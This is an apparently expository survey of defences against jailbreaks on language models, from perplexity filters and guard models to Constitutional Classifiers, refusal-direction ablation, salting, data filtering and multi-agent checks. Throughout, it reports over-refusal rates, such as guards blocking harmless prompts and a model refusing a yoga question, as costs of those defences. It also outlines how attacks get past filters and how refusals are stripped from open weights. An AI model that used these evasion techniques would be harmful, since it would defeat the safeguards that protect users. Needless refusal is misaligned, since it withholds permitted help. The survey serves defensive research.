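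False confidence may be the most serious objection, because it can leave a layered system less safe than a simple one. Knight and Leveson recount that advocates of N-version programming expected voting to let each program be less reliable and to save on checking. One proposal was to get the versions from hobbyist programmers by mail order. An operator of AI filters might likewise add a second filter and accept a miss rate of 20% from each instead of 10%. If the filters fail independently, the pair misses 4%, but if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12%, which is more than the 10% that the original filter missed alone.

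## What can filters and changes to the prompt stop?

Filters and prompt changes are the easiest defences to add because they don't require retraining the model. Some stop one kind of attack almost completely but do nothing about the rest, so their value in a combined defence depends heavily on which attacks the operator expects.

### Perplexity filters and keyword lists

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated search for strings of nonsense that, tacked onto a harmful request, get a model to comply. A perplexity filter catches such strings by measuring how predictable a prompt is. A language model assigns each token $x_i$ a probability given the tokens before it, and the filter averages over the prompt $X$:

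$$\log \text{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$$

If the result exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the prompt. Suppose the model gives a typical token of ordinary English a probability of 1 in 20 and a token of nonsense 1 in 10,000. Ordinary English averages about 3.0 and nonsense about 9.2. But 20 tokens of nonsense after 180 ordinary ones raise the average only to 3.6, so a second version of the filter checks short windows of text and blocks the prompt if any window's average is too high.

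Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter on five small open models. Both caught nearly every nonsense string, but they also blocked 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions respectively. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) praises perplexity filters for rarely blocking legitimate users, but these figures don't support that.

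Perplexity measures only how surprising a prompt's wording is, so a filter based on it can miss attacks written in fluent prose. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so their filter let all of them through. When they made the automated search for attacks favour predictable text, it mostly produced weak attacks, but they warned that better search methods might change this. Peng and colleagues describe such a method, AutoDAN, which evolves coherent jailbreak prompts that get past perplexity filters. Researchers still use the filter as a baseline for newer methods, as in *SelfGrader* (2026), but it is no longer a serious defence against jailbreaks in general.

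A keyword list is even simpler, and checking text against it takes almost no time. But it can block harmless questions, such as a student's question about the history of a nerve agent, because they contain a listed name. It also misses harmful requests that use a different name for the same agent.

### Rewriting the request

Some defences try to break the attack without first detecting it. In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt and the main model receives only the new version. Jain and colleagues found that the attack's nonsense text rarely survived the rewrite. The attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack attached. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing can restore a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it helps little if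 the model rarely refused them to begin with.

Paraphrasing also reduced performance on ordinary instructions, by about 10% for two of the models and 15% for a third. Sometimes the paraphrasing model answered the question instead of rewriting it, so Vicuna received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. The user also has to wait for an extra model call to finish before the answer begins.

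Retokenisation changes how the software splits a prompt into tokens without changing the wording, for example by splitting "studying" into "study" and "ing". This can disrupt nonsense strings, which depend on exact tokens. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. However, Vicuna also answered 11% of the plain harmful requests, up from 6%, perhaps because its safety training had covered only text split in the usual way. Retokenisation adds hardly any delay, but the prompt takes up more tokens and answers get somewhat worse.

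SmoothLLM, the method that takes a majority vote over altered copies of a request, alters them with random typos. The application counts each answer as a refusal or a compliance and returns one from the winning side. If the attack survives the typos in any one copy with probability $\alpha$, then with an odd number of copies $N$ it wins the vote with probability

$$P(\text{attack wins}) = \sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

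With nine copies, an attack that survives the typos 10% of the time wins the majority vote about 0.09% of the time, while one that survives 90% of the time wins 99.9% of the time. The software draws the typos separately for each copy, so the copies are independent in a way that filters rarely are. The vote makes the likelier outcome even more likely, so it almost always defeats a string that depends on exact characters. It can fail every time against a role-play in ordinary English, which stays intelligible with a few typos, as an honest request does.

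Running nine copies also takes nine times the computation, although the model can process them in parallel. Typos damage requests in which every character matters, such as questions about code. Paraphrasing, retokenisation and SmoothLLM all date from 2023, when optimised nonsense was the new threat. They are still reasonable defences against it, but attackers now send a good deal of readable prose.

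### Reminders, and a test against a persistent attacker

Safety reminders can go before the user's text or, in a "sandwich", both before and after it. They add a few tokens and no noticeable delay, but a stern reminder may make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

A developer can also use software to search for the most effective wording. The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, finds attacks that beat it, changes the suffix to make refusals more probable, and repeats with fresh attacks. Attackers run a similar search with the opposite goal. The developer's search usually requires the model's weights, the resulting suffix may be unreadable, and there is no particular reason to expect it to work on attacks unlike those in the search. However the developer chooses the wording, it helps only if it influences the model more than the attacker's words do.

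In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long such measures last. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a system prompt and had one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro try to extract them from another, with Google's built-in filters turned off. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacking model sent ten prompts, received the replies, and built on whatever had worked best.

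| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Input screen: a pattern list, then a model that looks for injections | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Labels that rank the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Safety rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |

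After 25 rounds, most of these defences still seemed fairly effective. The sandwich defence, for instance, had leaked only a small part of its instructions. A developer who stopped testing at that point, after 250 attacks, would have badly overestimated how well the defences worked.

The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. In repeated runs with the filter alone and with all the defences together, Deep and colleagues counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the full set of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a whole secret.

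The test all but guaranteed the perfect score. The scoring program counted a leak when a reply contained a secret or a run of words from the prompt, and the filter blocked replies on the same kind of match. A reply that encoded the secret would have passed the filter and counted as safe, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also give no false positive rate, and several of them work for a company that sells security testing. Still, the result shows that the filter stops exact copies of a secret however thoroughly an attacker has fooled the model, which no other defence achieved on its own.

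This works because the program only has to check whether the reply contains any of a few known strings. The check has an exact answer, which nothing in the prompt can change. Instructions for making a poison can't be listed in the same way, because they can be written in any language, in any order and at any level of detail. Many of the sentences could also appear in a chemistry textbook. Deciding whether a text is harmful requires judging its meaning, and only another model can do that at the speed of a chat service. That model will make some errors, and an attacker can try to fool it too.

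Even for secrets, a better remedy is to keep them out of the prompt. Deep and colleagues advise developers to let ordinary software hold credentials instead, so that the model has none to leak.

### Guard models

A guard model is often a small language model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. It outputs either a label or a probability that the text is unsafe. If it outputs a probability, the operator can choose the threshold for blocking.

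*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently tested 33 such systems, including general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. On plainly worded harmful requests, the best dedicated guard, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% and took about a fifth of a second each. It blocked none of 300 harmless requests. That is a good result, but the test left out borderline cases, and zero in 300 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1%.

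Guard models did much worse on disguised requests. Waibl and colleagues wrapped both harmful and harmless questions in known jailbreak styles. The dedicated detectors blocked about half of the harmless ones (median 50.4%), compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. One commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also blocked 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the dedicated detectors react more to whether a prompt looks like an attack than to what is being requested. This matters more for services whose users write fiction or paste in odd-looking text. It may matter less to other operators, since few people put harmless questions in a jailbreak. The general-purpose models were slower, by a factor of 37 at the median. Across both kinds, 17 of 19 systems detected one method of disguising text less than half the time.

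Newer or larger general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but it caught only about one percentage point more of the attacks.

Guards also differ in how their developers have balanced catching attacks against allowing harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces its own guard, found that several leading guards flagged harmless prompts more often when they contained more words typical of injections, much as a keyword list would. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 largely avoided needless refusals but detected less. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which also promotes a rival system, Llama Guard 4 blocked only 0.1% of harmless prompts and had an overall detection rate of 54% on jailbreaks collected from real users.

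Attackers can target a filter as well as the model it protects. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports 49 harmful prompts with nonsense suffixes that fooled a small classifier. Large general-purpose models still rated between 49% and 96% of them as dangerous, depending on the model, because the harmful request was still readable before the suffix. Wei and colleagues warned about this gap between a sophisticated model and a simpler safeguard. Closing it adds time and expense to every request.

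Published scores should also be read with some caution. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model came first by a wide margin with 97%, but another Mistral model had written part of the test. After the testers had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed.

### Checking the answer instead of the question

An input check has to predict what the model will do with a request, while an output check can be applied to what the model wrote. *Foundational Challenges* calls output checking a very strong baseline when there is a reliable way to identify harmful outputs. It also reports that sceptics such as Willison object that extra checks are "security by complexity", and that a sufficiently resourceful attacker should be able to get around them.

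Output checks have their own drawbacks. The system has already used computation to generate an answer by the time the check blocks it. Chat services also display words as the model produces them, so the operator must either hold back the whole answer until the check is finished or check it as it appears and cut it off partway, which leaves the user with whatever came before the cut.

### Constitutional Classifiers

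The strongest filters with published results come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not of how to purify restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers in each category, and software then translated them, reworded them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers used the results to fine-tune one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

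After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a single method that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded, although some got answers to several questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in deployment.

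Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the prompts from this contest against different combinations of defenses. With the model's safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of what the input classifier had missed.

An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-made jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and the system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got past it on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. They had an advantage over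 real attackers because they could see from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the contest.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced the remaining weaknesses to checking the question and answer separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. These tricks also reduced the model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to 49% with one trick and to 32% with another. Because the loss varied, a determined attacker might find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

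The successor therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. This was more expensive, so the developers put a much cheaper check in front of it, a linear probe. At each token, the probe takes the activations $\psi_t$ that the main model has computed anyway and calculates

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on scores averaged over 16 tokens keeps one odd word from triggering it. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe passes roughly 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

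The table compares four systems. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Classifier cost, with the older design as 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
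| Exchange classifier alone | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in seven. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for either the third or the last system, but experts working outside the contest later found one for the third, with considerable effort and automated tools.

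The refusal rate has fallen from 0.38% to 0.05% since 2025, but most of that fall probably doesn't come from the new design. The older design, rebuilt for this comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. New training data or different thresholds may explain the drop from 0.38% to 0.073%.

Other companies use similar components. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys how large developers screen traffic, reports that Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini's activations to catch misuse for cyberattacks. It also describes an OpenAI guard model that reasons about a written policy before deciding. Because this is slow, OpenAI's own products use small classifiers to choose what the guard model examines, and sometimes run the check while the conversation continues. The user then doesn't have to wait, but may see a harmful answer before the check finishes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers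 a constitutional classifier with open weights, which is useful to firms that use other models because Anthropic doesn't supply its own classifiers separately.

Anthropic's refusal rates are low partly because the tested classifiers cover only weapons capable of mass harm, which hardly anyone asks about. These classifiers would let a fraudulent email pass. Needless refusals mostly affect people whose work is close to the forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and the probe in the later system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

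## What does changing the model itself add?

If an attack gets past a filter, the model may still answer it. Developers can also change the model itself so that it refuses more attacks or lacks the knowledge an attacker wants. These changes don't add a check to each request, but retraining can disrupt other abilities that depend on the same weights.

### Training a model to refuse

A model fine-tuned for safety may refuse a disguised request that a small guard model would miss, because the model that refuses is also the one that has to understand the request. However, over-refusal is harder to correct in the model than in a filter. An operator can fix an overcautious filter by moving its threshold, but an overcautious model usually needs more training.

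Adversarial training searches for attacks that work and trains the model to refuse them. In the usual formulation, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a(x))\right]$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $A$ is the set of disguises that the developer's search covers, and $L$ is high when the model complies with the disguised request $a(x)$. The inner step finds the disguise that works best on the current model, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model refuses it. The search then starts again, because the new weights have different weaknesses, and this repetition makes the method expensive. The formula also shows why the method may not help against new kinds of attack. Only the disguises in $A$ count, so a model that has trained against machine-made nonsense may still fall for a persuasive role-play.

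### The refusal direction

Refusal turns out to have a surprisingly simple form inside many models. A model computes its output in a series of layers, and its activations at each layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At each layer $l$, and at each token position $i$ between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, they averaged the activations for the harmful instructions ($\mu$) and for the harmless ones ($\nu$), then subtracted:

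$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

This gave one candidate direction for each layer and position. They tried the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusal rather than only correlating with it.

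The same discovery shows how fragile refusal training is. Arditi and colleagues found that someone who has the weights can permanently remove a model's refusals without retraining it. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

A safety instruction in the prompt can still protect a model whose refusal direction has been removed. The smallest Llama 2 model, altered in this way, gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, and to 79.9% without that prompt. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the alteration leaves intact the model's ability to follow instructions, including instructions to be safe. But anyone who can alter the weights can also leave out the prompt.

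### LLM Salting

Researchers at the security firm Sophos also based a defence, LLM Salting, on the refusal direction. Many companies run the same few models with little customisation, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on one copy and use it on all the others. Passwords used to have a similar problem. Websites store them in scrambled form, and attackers would scramble huge numbers of likely passwords in advance, then look for matches in stolen data. Adding random data, called a "salt", to each password before scrambling it makes this preparation useless. LLM Salting changes the refusal direction to try to make prepared jailbreaks useless too.

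Vörös (2025), in *Locking it down*, describes the procedure. It begins by finding the refusal direction $r^*$ with the method of Arditi and colleagues. Fine-tuning then uses a mixture of 90% ordinary requests and 10% harmful ones, and minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{salt}}$$

The first part, cross-entropy, is the standard measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. It keeps the answers coherent and preserves refusals where the model already refused. The second part penalises the model when its activations $x$ on harmful requests line up with the old refusal direction. The measure of alignment is cosine similarity,

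$$\cos(x, r^*) = \frac{x \cdot r^*}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert r^*\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Vörös applied the penalty at layers 16 to 20, where the activations were closest to $r^*$ during refusals. The model should still refuse, but with a different internal pattern. Without the penalty, fine-tuning left the direction almost unchanged.

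Vörös tested salting on two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, using 300 prepared attacks for each. The attacks were nonsense strings from the automated search by Zou and colleagues, and all of them worked on the original models. Salting cut the success rate from 100% to 2.75% on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. Fine-tuning on the same data without the penalty, or changing the system prompt, cut it only to about 40–60%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at about 47% and 49%, within normal variation.

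The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is good evidence that the penalty itself has an effect. It also shows that these attacks are brittle, since a different system prompt was enough to stop around half of them. Vörös found that the attack strings push the activations for a harmful request towards those for a harmless one in normal models, but not in the salted models. He suggests that salting roughly reverses the refusal direction, so the same push makes refusal more likely.

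The results come from the vendor's own test of one type of attack on two small models from 2023. Vörös leaves larger models and fluent machine-written jailbreaks to future work. The test also left out human-written jailbreaks. There is less reason to expect salting to stop these, because they don't depend on an exact string tuned to one set of weights.

Vörös also didn't test attacks prepared against the salted model. Someone with the salted weights could run the search again, so salting makes most sense for a company that salts a public model and keeps its version private. Vörös and Gelman claim in *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) that attackers would have to prepare new attacks for every salted copy. But the experiment only tested whether attacks transfer from an original model to a salted one, not whether they transfer between salted copies. Unlike a password salt, which is random, the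 penalty pushes every copy away from the same fixed direction, so two companies that salted the same model in the same way might end up with copies that are vulnerable to the same attacks.

The test also didn't measure over-refusal. Peng and colleagues, who classify salting as "system-level", write that it doesn't reduce utility, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The harmful requests for training and testing both came from AdvBench, and Vörös doesn't state whether the two sets overlapped. If they did, the salted models may have done better than they would on unfamiliar requests. Vörös presented the work in October 2025 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, but there appears to be no published conference paper or independent replication. Salting is promising, but only one test supports it, and Vörös himself recommends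 using it alongside filters.

### Steering the answer and reading activations

A model's operator can also intervene while it generates an answer, without changing its weights. Safety-aware decoding changes the probabilities from which the software picks each word. One method, SafeDecoding, raises the probability of safety disclaimers and lowers that of phrases typical of a successful jailbreak. Suppose a jailbroken model would start its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time, "Sorry" 10% of the time and something else otherwise. If the software divides the probability of "Sure" by ten, multiplies that of "Sorry" by ten and rescales the total to 100%, the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 85%. The first words matter because a model tends to continue in the way it began.

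Unlike an output filter, this method can make the model refuse before it writes any harmful text. But Peng and colleagues warn that it can also make the model refuse innocent requests that contain sensitive words, a weakness it shares with keyword lists.

An activation monitor looks for signs of harm in the model's internal computation, without changing the answer. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers is one example. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend such monitors as one layer of a defence because they can be harder to get around than text filters. An attacker can write a request in code, but the model has to work out what it means to answer it, and the probe may pick up traces of that meaning.

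Cunningham and colleagues had to solve a problem with the training labels. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every token so that it can stop an answer partway. If a conversation begins innocently and turns harmful later, ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly rating the beginning as harmless. They therefore weighted each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

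where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over recent tokens and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. The tokens that look most harmful dominate the training, so the innocent beginning hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting makes a confident false alarm very costly to the probe.

A probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attempted jailbreaks collected from human testers, with the threshold set to block 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, while probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe's scores also matched the separate classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other, so adding the probe to a text classifier is more useful than adding a second text classifier.

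A probe depends on the model's internals, so it can fail when the inputs or the model changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones. This matters because users of deployed assistants often paste in whole documents.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied what happens when a company updates the model and keeps the old probe. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured this false positive rate again after the update. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

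A common check, which measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, would not have revealed this problem. That figure barely changed in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of the prompts stays the same, but many more harmless ones cross a fixed threshold.

The operator can repair this easily by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study. The operator also has to keep the stored set secure, because when Shire and Kim tampered with 1% of it, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

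In one model that Shire and Kim fine-tuned, safety training shifted the monitor's false positive rate more than the same amount of general training did. Retraining a model to resist new jailbreaks may therefore change how often its monitor raises false alarms, so developers should recalibrate the monitor each time.

### When anyone can download the weights

Filters, decoding rules and monitors work only while the defender runs the model. Once an attacker has downloaded it, only the protection in the weights remains, and the work on the refusal direction shows how easily someone can undo refusal training. The developer also can't recall the downloaded copies. This is why changes to the model matter most when its weights are public, and why developers of such models have looked for changes that go deeper than training the model to refuse.

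One such change is unlearning, which may involve finding and deleting the parameters most closely tied to dangerous knowledge. If it worked fully, a jailbreak would have no such knowledge to extract, but in practice the knowledge tends to come back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests and reports that at most a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undid the existing protections against tampering. One explanation is that fine-tuning adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there.

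Circuit breaking tries to disrupt the model's processing of harmful material. It trains small add-on sets of weights with two aims. On harmless examples, the activations should stay as they were, while on harmful ones they should end up at right angles to what they were. If $h_0$ stands for the original activations and $h$ for the new ones, the quantity to minimise is, leaving out the weighting between the two parts,

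$$\lVert h(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert + \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_{\text{harm}}), h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\bigr)$$

The second part resembles the salting penalty, but salting moves the model away from one known direction and is meant to keep it refusing coherently. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's whole representation of the harmful text, so that even if the model doesn't refuse, it has little usable information for producing a harmful answer.

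Developers can combine circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the attack disturbs the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt. The disturbance doesn't have to match anything a person could type, so this training may also cover attacks that nobody has written yet. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding this training to circuit breaking made little difference overall, though it helped against some attacks that change the prompt.

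Their own proposal was to keep the knowledge out from the start. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, software searched the documents for terms connected with biological weapons. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, 8–9% of the total. For the last phase of training, the milder filter ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

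O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard set, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On ordinary multiple choice, filtering lowered scores, but slightly less than circuit breaking did. Neither method noticeably reduced general ability.

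When the team tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Circuit breaking failed quickly, even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated Wikipedia articles. A company that adapts an open model for some innocent purpose could therefore remove circuit breaking without knowing it. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles did not change what the filtered models knew about the dangerous topics.

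O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle. Even the relatively harmless collection of documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000.

Filtering didn't help when the prompt supplied the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions, filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer, while models with circuit breaking still did badly. Combining the two methods gave the best results overall. The combination resisted both direct disturbances of the activations and prompts full of worked examples better than filtering alone, and did about as well as filtering on the other tests.

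No model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The results for each attack alone suggest that this is because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the remaining filtering does not protect against supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who uses both may gain little, because a person who can find the documents could also read them without the model.

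Filtering training data seems to work much better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have removed toxic text and found that the models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from few documents, so a developer can withhold them, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can emerge anyway. If they are right, filtering could help keep a model from advising on pathogens but would do little to stop it writing abuse or a fraudulent email.

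The evidence is also limited to small, text-only models without chatbot training, tested on a single subject with multiple-choice questions. Larger models might infer the missing facts from the remaining training data. Developers must choose which topics to filter before pretraining and can't add one later without starting again. The filter also removes legitimate biology that a vaccine researcher might want. O'Brien and colleagues see the method's main weakness as an advantage for models that a company hosts itself, because the company could keep the withheld material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user.

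## What do staged checks and cooperating models add?

Some defences do more work on each request than a single guard model does, either by checking it in stages or by dividing the check among several model instances. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 17 defence studies, 35% of which use several instances. Developers hope that deliberation will catch harm that a quick check misses and avoid blocking harmless answers that look suspicious. Having a model write out its reasoning seems to help, but adding more copies of the same model often reduces one kind of error while increasing another.

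### How AutoDefense reaches a verdict

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, built a filter that reads only the model's answer. It never sees the user's prompt, because a jailbreak that fooled the first model might fool the filter too. Software puts the answer into a template along with OpenAI's content policy and passes it to a group of "agents", which here are just model instances with different instructions. In the full version there are three:

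1. The intention analyser describes what the answer seems meant to achieve.
2. The prompt analyser guesses which questions could have produced it. The guesses leave out the jailbreak's wording, so a disguised request may reappear in a plain form that the model's safety training recognises.
3. The judge reads both analyses and declares the answer valid or invalid. If it is invalid, the user gets a fixed refusal instead.

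A coordinator prompts the agents in a set order. A two-agent version merges the first two roles, and a one-agent version has a single model work through all the steps in one reply.

Zeng and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers to 390 harmful questions, using a jailbreak that succeeded 55.74% of the time. Three agents running on LLaMA-2-13B cut this to 7.95%, compared with 21.28% for the guard model Llama Guard. The agents also blocked 6.76% of 1,000 harmless everyday answers, which is a lot for a chat service.

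The benefit of adding agents depended on the model that ran them:

| Model running the agents | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | Harmless answers blocked, one agent | Harmless answers blocked, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
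| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Going from one agent to three reduced both kinds of error for only two of the nine models, LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-33B. For the other seven, one kind of error fell and the other rose. Adjusting the threshold on an ordinary filter has a similar effect and requires no extra agents.

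Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and two further jailbreaks. More agents made the filter more lenient every time. On one of the new jailbreaks, going from one agent to three raised the number of harmful answers let through from 6 to 139 out of 215 and cut the number of acceptable answers blocked from 110 to 19 out of 175. Wit and Pang conclude that multi-agent systems resist jailbreaks better, "especially by reducing false negatives", but they use "false negative" to mean an acceptable answer that the filter blocks. The term usually means a harmful answer that the filter lets through, so a reader could wrongly conclude that adding agents reduced the number of those.

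They suggest that splitting the task may leave each agent without a view of the whole. The jailbreak produces an answer in two parts, often a polite refusal followed by a reply in another persona, and the agents tended to judge the whole answer fine because of the opening refusal. Some of the 139 are debatable, though, because another language model decided which answers counted as harmful.

### AegisLLM

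*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to run checks before and after a request is answered. An orchestrator reads the request and sends it either to a responder, which answers it, or to a deflector, which refuses. An evaluator then checks the request and the answer together. If it flags a problem, the request goes back to the orchestrator with that feedback, and the orchestrator can then send it to the deflector.

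The developers also used software to improve the agents' instructions automatically. The software tries different wordings and worked examples, scores each version on labelled requests, and keeps what works, without retraining the model.

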